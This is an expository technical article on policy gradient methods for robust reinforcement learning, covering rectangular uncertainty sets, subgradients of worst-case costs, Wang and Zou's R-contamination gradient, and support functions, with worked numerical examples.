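# Policy gradient methods for robust reinforcement learning: how they work and when they converge

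## What robust reinforcement learning optimises

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, usually with the aim of keeping the total cost low. Policy gradient methods, one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, represent the decision rule, or policy, as a list of adjustable numbers. They calculate how the expected cost would change if each number changed slightly, then adjust the numbers to reduce it. Robust reinforcement learning uses the same procedure to minimise the policy's highest expected cost over a set of possible environments.

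Robustness is usually needed because a policy is trained in a simulator that differs from the real environment. Suppose engineers train the controller of a warehouse robot in simulation, and the real floor turns out slightly more slippery than the simulated one. A policy optimised for speed on the simulated floor may overshoot its corners on the real one. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace such mismatches to modelling error, environments that drift over time, unexpected disturbances and deliberate attacks. A robust policy gives the engineers an upper bound on expected cost. If the real dynamics lie anywhere in the set they planned for, the expected cost on the real floor cannot exceed the worst-case cost they computed beforehand. When they build the set from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov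 Decision Processes*, shows that if the set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, the bound holds with at least that probability. The bound applies to the average over many runs, and is no longer guaranteed once the real floor's dynamics fall outside the set.

The mismatch here is in the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. Corrupted observations, where the controller gets wrong information about its state, and poisoned training data, where someone tampers with the records it learns from, are separate problems with separate methods.

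### Costs, values and the policy gradient

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel P(s′|s,a), the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later costs, and a starting distribution μ fixes where the process begins. A policy π assigns to each state a probability π(a|s) for every action. Policies here are memoryless: they look at the current state and nothing else. The quantity to minimise is the expected discounted cost,

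J(π, P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

which never exceeds 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a cost a hundred steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

Two further functions break this total up. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the same cost when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. They determine each other through the Bellman equations:

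Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)  and  V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

We also need the discounted visitation distribution, which describes how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting less: d(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s). The factor 1−γ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The simplest way to store a policy is as a table with one free probability distribution per state, the direct parameterisation. For such a table the policy gradient theorem, which grew out of work by Williams in 1992 and by Sutton and colleagues in 1999, gives

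∂J/∂π(a|s) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) · Q(s,a).

The product of the first two factors is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The third factor is the cost of taking a in s and then following the current policy. If γ = 0.9 and d(s) = 0.2, the expected discounted number of visits is 2. If one action in that state has Q = 5 and another has Q = 3, moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second lowers the total cost by about 2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. Changing the policy also changes d, but the gradient needs no separate term for this because Q already includes the downstream costs. Since the action probabilities in a state must sum to one, only differences between its Q-values matter.

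Projected gradient descent uses this formula to compute the gradient, subtracts a small multiple of it from the table, and then replaces the result with the nearest table of valid probabilities.

### The robust objective

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single kernel P by an uncertainty set 𝒫 and solves

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

Researchers usually build 𝒫 around a nominal model, the kernel they estimated or simulated. They describe the inner maximum as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the kernel that gives it the highest cost. The adversary need not exist; it is a way to describe the worst-case cost. Costs can be uncertain too, but Grand-Clément treats that case as easier, and the difficulties below all come from uncertain transitions.

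Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the idea to Satia and Lave in 1973. The modern theory starts in 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to compute optimal robust policies efficiently, provided the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the computation to an adversary who chooses independently for each state but not for each action, a structure Epstein and Schneider had introduced in 2003.

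Some such restriction is hard to avoid. For a general set 𝒫, even finding the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very large class of apparently hard problems can also be solved efficiently. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors, restated here in terms of costs. The system moves along the links of a network of n points and incurs a cost of 1 at every point except one, called home. The adversary can choose any transition matrix on those links whose rows and columns each sum to one, and tries to keep the system away from home for as long as possible. The adversary can do no better than a tour that visits every other point once before returning home, so computing its best cost also determines whether the network has such a tour, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The example has only one action, so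 the hardness does not come from choosing a policy.

### Rectangular sets, and why they are pessimistic

Rectangularity is the name for the independence that makes the problem tractable. It comes in several strengths.

A set is sa-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets 𝒫ₛₐ, one per state-action pair. Wang and Zou use a simple example, R-contamination. With probability 1−R the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability R the adversary sends the system anywhere. What the adversary can achieve at one state and action is the support function,

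σₛₐ(V) = max over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′),

the largest expected next-state value available there. Under R-contamination it equals (1−R) times the nominal expectation plus R times the value of the worst state. If the nominal expectation is 10, the worst state has value 50 and R is 0.1, the support function is 14.

An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, so the adversary may have to choose the transition probabilities for all actions in a state jointly. Grand-Clément gives an example with one unknown number p between 0 and 1. From the start state, action one leads to a bad state with probability p, and action two leads there with probability 1−p. The bad state has cost 1, the alternative has cost 0, and both lead back to the start. Raising the probability of reaching the bad state under one action lowers it under the other. A policy that chooses each action with probability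 1/2 therefore reaches the bad state half the time for every p, and no policy can guarantee reaching it less often. An sa-rectangular adversary, with a separate number for each action, would make both actions lead to the bad state every time, doubling the cost. The example also shows why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets may have to randomise, whereas a deterministic policy suffices for sa-rectangular sets.

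The same example shows a limit of memoryless policies. Suppose p can only be 0 or 1. A policy with memory can toss its coin once, infer p from where it lands, and avoid the bad state from then on. At γ = 0.9 its worst-case cost is 0.45, against 2.37 for the best memoryless policy. Grand-Clément proves that this advantage disappears when the uncertainty set is compact, s-rectangular and convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. Some memoryless policy then attains the best possible worst-case cost. For other sets, a gradient method that searches only memoryless policies may find the best one and still do much worse than a policy with memory could.

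The third kind, r-rectangularity, comes from Goyal and Grand-Clement. Here every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of r underlying factors,

P(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) wᵢ(s′),

where each factor wᵢ is itself a distribution over next states. The weights φᵢ are known, and the adversary picks each factor from its own set. In their smallest example there are two states, one action and one factor, so both states share the same next-state distribution w. The adversary can choose w but cannot choose it differently for the two states. An s-rectangular set large enough to contain these models would have to admit every pair (w₁, w₂), including all those in which the states disagree. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular and, with one factor per state-action pair, r-rectangular. Neither of the two wider classes contains the other.

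Independence across states makes the adversary pessimistic because it allows combinations of bad luck that no single world could produce. Another of Grand-Clément's examples, with his rewards rescaled to costs between 0 and 1, shows how much this can matter. A one-step problem starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and one unknown p between 0 and 1 governs both. In A the sensible action costs p/2. In B there is a safe action that costs 1/2 and a gamble that costs 1−p. If p may differ between the states, the adversary can choose p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, so the policy has to play safe in B and the worst-case cost is 0.5. If p must be the same in both, the policy can mix the safe action and the gamble equally in B, and its cost is then 0.375 whatever p is. The rectangular model therefore overstates the achievable worst-case cost by a third. It also leads to the wrong policy,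 since always playing safe in B costs 0.5 when p = 1.

The standard example comes from medicine. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, describes a model in which states are health conditions and actions are treatments. A patient's genetics influence many transitions at once, so errors in the estimated transitions are likely to be correlated. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), on moving hospital patients into intensive care, criticises the sa-rectangular set it tests for ignoring this dependence. Goyal and Grand-Clement report that in their numerical examples the policy from a factor-based set did better than the s-rectangular one both in the worst case and under the nominal model. This result is encouraging, but it depends on having found the right factors.

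### The robust Bellman equation

What rectangularity buys is a recursion. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust value function of a policy satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ σₛₐ(V) ],

which is the ordinary Bellman equation with the expected next value replaced by the support function. For the optimal robust policy, a minimum over actions replaces the average over π.

Both equations have exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it, because the right-hand side is a γ-contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its size. Let V and W be two candidates and let δ be the largest gap between them in any state. For each distribution p, the average of V under p is at most δ above the average of W under p, and so at most σₛₐ(W) + δ. This includes the p that is worst for V, so σₛₐ(V) ≤ σₛₐ(W) + δ. Swapping V and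 W gives the same bound in the other direction, so σₛₐ(V) and σₛₐ(W) differ by at most δ. The discount multiplies this gap by γ, and neither averaging over actions nor taking the minimum over them can widen it. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds of substitution cut the error about tenfold.

That proof does not use independence across states, so the contraction holds without it, as Grand-Clément points out. With independence, the adversary can attain the maximum in every state at once with a single kernel, so the solution is the policy's worst-case cost. Without it, the recursion may combine the worst choices of incompatible models, as in the example with A and B, and return only an upper bound on that cost. Wang and Zou let the adversary switch kernels at every step, whereas Grand-Clément's adversary commits to one. Because of independence, both definitions lead to the same equation, and therefore the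 same values, for sa-rectangular sets.

### Why use gradients at all

There is little reason to use policy gradient methods on a small problem with a known rectangular uncertainty set, because dynamic programming can solve the robust Bellman recursion directly. It finds a policy within ε of optimal in time that grows logarithmically in 1/ε and polynomially in the size of the problem.

Dynamic programming works state by state, but a robot with cameras and a dozen joints has far too many states to enumerate. Policy gradients apply to any differentiable policy, including neural networks, and can work from sampled experience without a written-out model. They can also be used on sets that dynamic programming cannot handle. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give the simplest example, a set with just two kernels, P₁ and P₂. A Bellman recursion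 would let the adversary use P₁ in one state and P₂ in the next, but the set only allows the same kernel in every state. A gradient method only has to evaluate the policy under each kernel and take a descent step using the gradient for the worse one, or a subgradient if the two tie. However, Kitamura and colleagues show that on some such sets descent gets stuck before reaching an optimal policy.

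### Why descent works without an adversary

Even in an ordinary MDP it is not obvious that descent should arrive. The cost J is not convex in the policy table, because the probability of a path multiplies the policy's choices at successive states. In general, descent on a non-convex function may stop at a poor local minimum. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with a policy table and exact gradients this does not happen, provided the starting distribution μ gives every state positive probability. The reason is a property known as gradient dominance. For every policy π, with π⋆ an optimal policy,

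J(π) − J(π⋆) ≤ D · max over π′ of Σₛₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · ∂J/∂π(a|s),  with D = 1/((1−γ) min μ).

The maximum on the right is the largest first-order decrease in cost from moving towards any other policy. When it is zero, the policy is stationary, meaning that no small change reduces the cost to first order. By the inequality, the excess cost on the left must then be zero too.

The proof compares two weightings of the same mistakes. The excess cost of π is a sum of local mistakes, one per state, each weighted by how often the optimal policy visits that state. The gradient contains the same mistakes, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. Since the process starts in s with probability μ(s), the current policy's visitation d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), so the two weightings differ by a factor of at most D. A mistake can be absent from the gradient only if it occurs in a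 state that the current policy never reaches, and a covering μ rules out such states.

The constant D can be large. With a thousand states, uniform starts and γ = 0.99, it is 100,000. Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of projected gradient steps needed for accuracy ε by a multiple of |S||A|/((1−γ)⁶ε²) times the square of a mismatch term. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the mismatch term compares the optimal policy's visits with μ. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, credit Xiao with improving the dependence to 1/((1−γ)⁵ε) in 2022. These worst-case bounds show that the number of steps needed is polynomial, but they are less useful for predicting actual running times.

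Without the condition on μ, however, a policy can have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H+2 states in which the cost is lower only at the far end and every run starts at the near end. If the policy picks the forward action with probability below 1/4 in each state, then on long chains the gradient has length at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's cost exceeds the optimum by roughly H/8. An algorithm that uses the size of the gradient to judge whether it has converged would therefore accept this bad policy. The remedy is to train from scattered starting states, even if the deployed system always begins in the same one, and Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee carries over from one starting distribution to another. Scattered starts are easy to arrange in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

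An adversary makes it harder to show that a stationary policy is optimal, because several transition kernels can tie as the worst for a policy. Each has its own gradient, and a weighted average of those gradients can be zero even when none of them is zero.

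## The gradient of a worst-case cost

Ties between worst models produce kinks in the worst-case cost. In the earlier example with one unknown number p, restricting p to the values 0 and 1 leaves the adversary two models. Action one leads to the bad state if p = 1, and action two does if p = 0. Let x be the probability that the policy picks action one. At γ = 0.9, the policy's expected cost is 4.74x if p = 1 and 4.74(1−x) if p = 0. The graphs of these costs are straight lines that cross at x = 1/2. The adversary always picks the higher line, so the graph of the worst-case cost is a V with its tip at height 2.37. Its slope is −4.74 to the left of the tip and +4.74 to the right, and it has no single slope at the tip.

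Each model's own cost is smooth, and the kink appears only where the adversary switches from one model to the other. Since the adversary switches to whichever cost is about to be higher, the slope can only jump upwards. Kinks in a worst-case cost are therefore valleys and never peaks, which is why a substitute for the gradient always exists there. A vector u is a subgradient of a function f at θ if

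f(θ + h) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨u, h⟩ − (an error that shrinks faster than the length of h).

In the picture, the subgradients at the tip of the V are the slopes of all lines that pass through the tip without rising above the V. They take every value from −4.74 to 4.74.

### Danskin's theorem

Write θ for the policy's parameters, J(θ, P) for its cost under kernel P, and Φ(θ) for the maximum of J(θ, P) over the uncertainty set. Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1967, gives the subgradients of Φ:

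∂Φ(θ) = conv { ∇J(θ, P) : P is a worst model for θ }.

Here ∇ differentiates with respect to θ only, and conv denotes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. The ordinary policy gradient, computed in any worst model for the current policy, is a subgradient of Φ. If the worst model is unique, this subgradient is the gradient of Φ.

The textbook version of the theorem requires each J(θ, P) to be convex in θ, but policy costs are not convex. Kitamura and colleagues and *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) handle this in the same way. They assume that the gradient of each model's cost changes by at most L times the distance moved in θ, so adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to the cost makes it convex. The added term is the same for every model, so it does not change which models are worst. They apply the textbook theorem to the enlarged costs and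 then subtract the added term. For a policy table, Kitamura and colleagues use L = 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³ for every kernel, which is 3,600 for two actions at γ = 0.9. The uncertainty set must also be compact, and the costs and their gradients must vary continuously with the kernel. The set does not have to be rectangular, although rectangularity matters for the separate problem of finding a worst model.

The theorem also gives the slope in any particular direction. If the policy moves in direction h, the worst-case cost initially changes at the rate

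max over worst models P of ⟨∇J(θ, P), h⟩,

because among tied models the adversary moves to the one whose cost rises fastest. This has an awkward consequence for descent. At the tip of the V, the gradient for p = 1 recommends lowering x. As soon as x falls, the line for p = 0 becomes the higher one and the cost goes up. A step against a subgradient can thus raise the worst-case cost however short it is, and convergence proofs for subgradient methods have to allow for that. The equal-weight average of the two slopes is zero, which makes x = 1/2 a stationary policy.

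### Holding the worst model fixed

Danskin's formula differentiates J as if P were a constant. But the adversary picks P in response to the policy, so the worst model is a function P⋆(θ), and the chain rule would seem to require a second term for how P⋆ changes with θ, which could be very hard to compute. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, study sets that contain every next-state distribution that can be reached from the nominal one by moving probability a limited distance. For such sets P⋆ usually has no closed form, and they consider direct differentiation generally intractable without strong regularity assumptions.

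The second term is zero. Let P⋆ be the kernel that is worst at θ, held fixed as the policy changes. The worst-case cost Φ equals J(·, P⋆) at θ. Everywhere else Φ is at least as high, because the adversary can still choose P⋆ and may have a kernel with a higher cost. The gap Φ − J(·, P⋆) therefore has a minimum at θ, so if both functions are differentiable there, their gradients are equal. This argument doesn't require P⋆(θ) to be differentiable.

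Economists call this the envelope theorem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates it with V(θ) = max over a of (θa − a²/2). The best choice is a = θ, so V(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating θa − a²/2 with respect to θ while holding a fixed gives a, which equals θ at the best choice.

Freezing the model gives the correct slope but not the correct curvature. With a frozen, θa − a²/2 is a straight line in θ, whereas V is curved, so a method that uses second derivatives has to account for the adversary's response. The uncertainty set also must not depend on the policy, because P⋆ might then be unavailable at θ + h and the comparison of the two curves would fail. The worst model has to be found again after each policy step, and a nearly worst model is not always good enough. At x = 0.501 in the V-shaped example, the two models' costs differ by less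 than 0.01, but their slopes have opposite signs.

With the worst kernel frozen, the ordinary policy gradient theorem applies to it. For a policy table,

∂Φ/∂π(a|s) = 1/(1−γ) · d⋆(s) · Q⋆(s,a),

where d⋆ and Q⋆ are the visitation distribution and the action-value function under P⋆. Neither may come from the nominal model. For an sa-rectangular set, Q⋆ is the robust action-value function

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ σₛₐ(V),

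with V the robust value function. One detail matters when the policy gives an action zero probability. The adversary's choice of kernel for that action then has no effect on the cost, so every choice ties as worst, and the tied models assign the action different values. The policy can only raise the action's probability from zero, however, and by the directional formula the slope for that move uses the largest of those values. This is the robust Q again.

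Hafsi and colleagues reach a matching result for problems with a finite number of steps by differentiating the Bellman recursion backwards from the last step. If the worst-case law is unique, the recursion gives the classical policy gradient with that law held fixed. If several laws tie for worst, they obtain separate forward and backward slopes. In terms of costs, these are respectively the largest and smallest slopes over the tied laws.

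### A disputed derivation

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) is an earlier attempt to derive a robust policy gradient. It aims to minimise a worst-case cost while keeping a second worst-case cost, such as a measure of safety violations, under a budget. The paper writes the objective as a sum over trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the worst kernel, and differentiates the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm contains the worst kernel's transition probabilities, which depend on the policy, so their derivatives should appear in the result. The paper drops them from one line to the next without giving a reason.

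Wang and Zou call this a mistake. They say Russel and colleagues ignored the dependence of the worst kernel on the policy, and so derived a gradient that contains the ordinary Q-function instead of the robust one. The proof does ignore that dependence, but the envelope argument shows that the missing term is zero if the kernel is the exact and only worst one. Whether the gradient uses the wrong Q-function depends on which kernel generates the trajectories. Russel and colleagues weight the policy's score terms by observed trajectory costs. If the trajectories follow the exact worst kernel, those costs average out to the Q-function of that kernel, which is the robust Q. But their algorithm chooses each "worst-case" transition using the returns of simulated trajectories, not a robust value function, so nothing ensures that the kernel is the worst one, and with any other kernel both the Q-values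 and the gradient are wrong.

Danskin's theorem does not fix a problem in how Russel and colleagues treat the constraint. Their objective contains two maxima, one for the cost and one for the safety measure, and each may have a different worst kernel. They use a single kernel for both, on the grounds that a real system follows only one trajectory. But the derivative of a sum of two maxima is the sum of two gradients, each taken at its own worst kernel. Under a shared kernel, the cost or the safety measure may be below its worst case, and the update then no longer descends the objective they set out to optimise.

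### R-contamination and the worst-state term

Wang and Zou derive their own gradient for R-contamination, where the calculation can be done by hand. The adversary, as before, chooses the next state with probability R at every step. If P₀ is the nominal model and w the state with the highest robust value, the support function is

σₛₐ(V) = (1−R) Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) + R V(w).

The worst destination, w, is the same from every state and after every action, so the adversary responds to a policy only by choosing w. For most other uncertainty sets, the response is more complicated. For norm balls around the nominal model, for instance, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a closed form for the worst kernel, which shifts probability towards costly states by amounts that depend on the policy.

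To get the gradient, start from the robust value equations:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a),  Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ(1−R) Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γR V(w).

Differentiate with w held fixed, which the envelope argument permits as long as one state is strictly the worst. Write u(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) for the effect of changing the policy in state s alone. Then

∇V(s) = u(s) + γ(1−R) Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′) + γR ∇V(w).

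The middle term contains ∇V at the next state, so the equation can be substituted into itself again and again. Let G(s) be the expected sum of the local effects u along a nominal trajectory from s, discounted by γ(1−R) per step. The substitution produces

∇V(s) = G(s) + γR/(1−γ+γR) · ∇V(w).

Setting s = w leaves one equation for ∇V(w), with solution ∇V(w) = (1−γ+γR)/(1−γ) · G(w). Putting this back and averaging over the starting distribution gives Wang and Zou's formula,

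∇J = Σₛ μ(s) G(s) + γR/(1−γ) · G(w).

The gradient's two terms cover different parts of the same trajectory. Until the adversary first intervenes, the system follows the nominal model from its usual start, and G measures the effects of a policy change during that stretch. The discount γ(1−R) combines ordinary discounting with the probability that no intervention has happened yet. Each intervention moves the system to the worst state, w, where a new nominal stretch begins. The expected discounted number of interventions is γR/(1−γ), since one occurs with probability R at every step. With R = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, so over long horizons the policy's behavior after reaching w can dominate the gradient. When R = 0, the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary policy gradient.

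If two states tie for worst, J may have a kink. Wang and Zou prove that the formula still gives a subgradient there, using either tied state as w. They also show that kinks are rare, because the robust cost changes by at most k|A|/(1−γ)² times the distance moved in θ, where k bounds the gradients of the action probabilities. Any function with such a bound has a gradient almost everywhere.

### A two-state example

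Suppose there is a good state g and a bad state b, with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1. In g, the safe action costs 0.05 and stays in g, while the risky action costs nothing but moves to b with probability 0.2. State b costs 1 and returns to g. The system starts in g, and the policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing the risky action.

At the all-safe policy, p = 0, state b is the worst state, and the robust value equations are

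V(g) = 0.05 + 0.81 V(g) + 0.09 V(b),  V(b) = 1 + 0.81 V(g) + 0.09 V(b).

Subtracting one from the other gives V(b) − V(g) = 0.95, so V(g) = 1.355 and V(b) = 2.305. The risky action lowers the immediate cost by 0.05 but raises the expected later cost by 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.1539, so its robust Q is 0.1039 higher than that of the safe action. This difference is the local effect u(g), and u(b) is zero because there is no choice of action in b.

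An all-safe policy stays in g until the first intervention, which contributes 1/0.19 = 5.263 visits to g at a discount of 0.81 per step. Each stretch that starts in b reaches g one step later and contributes 0.81/0.19 = 4.263 visits. Multiplying this by the 0.9 expected interventions gives 3.837, for a total of 9.1 visits. The slope of the cost in p is 9.1 × 0.1039 = 0.945, so the policy should stay at p = 0.

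| Calculation at p = 0 | Discounted visits to g | Extra cost of the risky action | Slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full robust gradient | 9.1 | 0.1039 | 0.945 |
| Worst-state term dropped | 5.263 | 0.1039 | 0.547 |
| Nominal model, R = 0 | 10 | 0.121 | 1.21 |

Differentiating the value equations directly confirms the first row. Let D = V(b) − V(g). For any p, the equations reduce to

D = (0.95 + 0.05p)/(1 + 0.162p),  V(g) = 10 · [0.05(1−p) + (0.09 + 0.162p) D].

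At p = 0, D is 0.95 and its derivative is 0.05 − 0.162 × 0.95 = −0.1039. The derivative of V(g) is 10 × (−0.05 + 0.1539 − 0.09 × 0.1039) = 0.945. As a numerical check, raising p from 0 to 0.01 increases V(g) from 1.355 to 1.3644.

The robust slope is smaller than the nominal one because the adversary sends the system to b a tenth of the time whatever the policy does, so playing safe does less to avoid b. This difference can change which action is better. If the safe action costs 0.145 instead of 0.05, the risky action is worse by 0.0089 under the nominal Q-values of the all-safe policy, but better by 0.0065 under the robust ones. A gradient method that used the nominal Q would then stay at the all-safe policy, even though taking some risk would lower the worst-case cost.

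Dropping the worst-state term is a different kind of error, because it leaves the Q-values correct and changes only how much weight each state gets. In this example, which has one decision, the slope shrinks but keeps its sign. In a larger problem, a state that the system reaches only after being sent to w would get no weight, so its action probabilities would never improve. Hafsi and colleagues report that in experiments on small finite problems, keeping the full backward recursion for the derivative was important for the accuracy of the learned policy, which suggests that such omissions matter in practice.

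### Softmax and other differentiable policies

In large problems, the policy is rarely a table of free probabilities. A common alternative is the softmax policy, which gives each action a real-valued score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Danskin's theorem and the two-term formula still hold, because the choice of parameterization affects the formula only through ∇π(a|s). The worst kernel, the robust Q-values and the visits depend on the action probabilities, not on how they are parameterized. Wang and Zou require only that each probability be differentiable in θ with a bounded gradient. Softmax policies meet this condition, as do neural networks with suitably smooth activation functions.

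When a policy network shares parameters between states, the weight given to each state in the gradient matters more than it does for a tabular policy. One parameter change may lower the cost in one state and raise it in another, and how often each state is visited under the worst kernel determines which effect is larger. Leaving out the worst-state term can then reverse the sign of the slope.

A softmax policy that almost always takes a bad action can also have a very small gradient. In the two-state example, let θ be the score of the risky action minus that of the safe action, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope in θ is the slope in p multiplied by p(1−p). At p = 0.99, the robust cost from g is 2.16, which is 0.81 more than under the all-safe policy. The slope in p is 0.70, but the slope in θ is only 0.007, even though both states are visited often. The gradient formula carries over unchanged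 from tables to softmax policies, but a bound on excess cost in terms of the gradient does not.

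## Finding the worst model for a given policy

Every gradient formula so far needs a worst kernel for the current policy. Finding one is the inner problem, in which the policy π stays fixed and the adversary maximises J(π, P) over the kernels P in 𝒫.

For a rectangular set, the inner problem is an MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions. In the sa-rectangular case, each state of this MDP is a pair (s,a) and each action is a next-state distribution from 𝒫ₛₐ. The adversary collects c(s,a), the chosen distribution generates the next state, and the fixed policy picks the next action. In the s-rectangular case, the adversary acts once per state and picks the distributions for all actions in that state together. If the set is not rectangular, a choice in one state restricts the choices in others, and the inner problem is not an ordinary MDP.

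The standard method for rectangular sets finds the robust value function by iterating the robust Bellman equation, then forms a transition kernel from the distributions that attain the maxima. If the iteration stops early, at an estimate V within δ of the robust value function in every state, the cost under the resulting kernel can fall short of the worst case by up to 2γδ/(1−γ), which is 18δ at γ = 0.9.

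Computing the support functions takes most of the time, since each round needs one for every state-action pair. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, point out that for common sets each one is a convex optimisation problem with about as many variables as there are states. Several popular sets allow a faster method.

### Support functions for three common sets

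If a state-action pair has three possible next states with values V = (0, 1, 3) and nominal probabilities P₀ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the nominal expectation is 0.5. Under R-contamination with R = 0.1, the support function is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75.

A total variation ball of radius β lets the adversary move up to β of probability between next states. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another raises the expectation by the difference in their values, so the adversary takes from the cheapest state and gives to the most expensive one:

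σ(V) = Σₛ′ P₀(s′)V(s′) + β (max V − min V).

With β = 0.1 the distribution becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the support function is 0.80. The formula assumes that the lowest-cost state has probability at least β. If it has less, the adversary takes all of its probability and continues with the next-lowest-cost state. For instance, with nominal probabilities (0.05, 0.85, 0.1), the adversary takes 0.05 from each of the first two states, which raises the expectation by 0.25 instead of 0.3.

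An L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change in the distribution. Call the change x. Its entries sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from V has no effect on Σ x(s′)V(s′). Subtract V̄, the plain average of V over the next states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is then at most β times the length of V − V̄, and it reaches this bound when x points in the direction of V − V̄. Hence

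σ(V) = Σₛ′ P₀(s′)V(s′) + β ‖V − V̄‖₂.

Here V̄ is 4/3 and the deviations are (−1.33, −0.33, 1.67), with length 2.16. A radius of 0.05 gives 0.5 + 0.108 = 0.608.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in relative terms, as KL(p‖P₀) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/P₀(s′)). It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a state that P₀ rules out, so a KL adversary cannot invent transitions, whereas the other three adversaries can. The support function has no closed formula, but it has a dual with a single unknown. For any λ > 0, let Z = Σ P₀(s′)exp(V(s′)/λ) and define the tilted distribution

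p_λ(s′) = P₀(s′) exp(V(s′)/λ) / Z.

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for every distribution p that P₀ allows,

Σ p(s′)V(s′) = λ log Z + λ KL(p‖P₀) − λ KL(p‖p_λ).

Inside the ball the second term is at most λβ, and the third is never positive. The expectation is therefore at most λβ + λ log Z for every λ. Both inequalities become equalities if p = p_λ and λ is such that KL(p_λ‖P₀) = β, so the lowest of these bounds is exact:

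σ(V) = min over λ > 0 of [ λβ + λ log Σₛ′ P₀(s′) exp(V(s′)/λ) ].

This is a search over one number, λ, however many next states there are. With β = 0.05, the best λ is about 3.42 and the support function is 0.818. Once β reaches −log 0.1 = 2.30, the adversary can put all the probability on the third state, and the support function stays at 3.

| Uncertainty set | Worst distribution | Support function |
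|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) | 0.500 |
| Contamination, R = 0.1 | (0.630, 0.180, 0.190) | 0.750 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | 0.800 |
| L2, radius 0.05 | (0.669, 0.192, 0.139) | 0.608 |
| KL, radius 0.05 | (0.579, 0.222, 0.199) | 0.818 |

The radii are in different units, so the last column does not rank the sets by severity. The middle state, which has value 1, is more informative. It loses probability under L2 because 1 is below the plain average of 4/3. It gains probability under KL because 1 is above the KL threshold, λ log Z = 0.65, which depends on how likely each state is under the nominal model.

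### One direction for every row

The total variation and L2 formulas are two cases of a formula for Lp balls. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Kumar, Derman and colleagues, writes the adversary's gain as βₛₐ κ(V), where κ(V) is the distance, in the conjugate norm, from V to the nearest constant vector. The conjugate norm's exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an L2 ball, the nearest constant is the average of the values. For an L1 ball, it is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, and κ is half the range. An L1 radius is twice the corresponding total variation radius, so this agrees with the total variation formula above.

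In terms of costs, the worst kernel for an sa-rectangular ball is

P⋆(s′|s,a) = P₀(s′|s,a) + βₛₐ z(s′).

The direction z depends on the robust value function but not on s or a, so the adversary always shifts probability towards the same states, those with worse robust values. Only the size of the shift varies with s and a. For a fixed policy, the change to the state transition matrix is therefore a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

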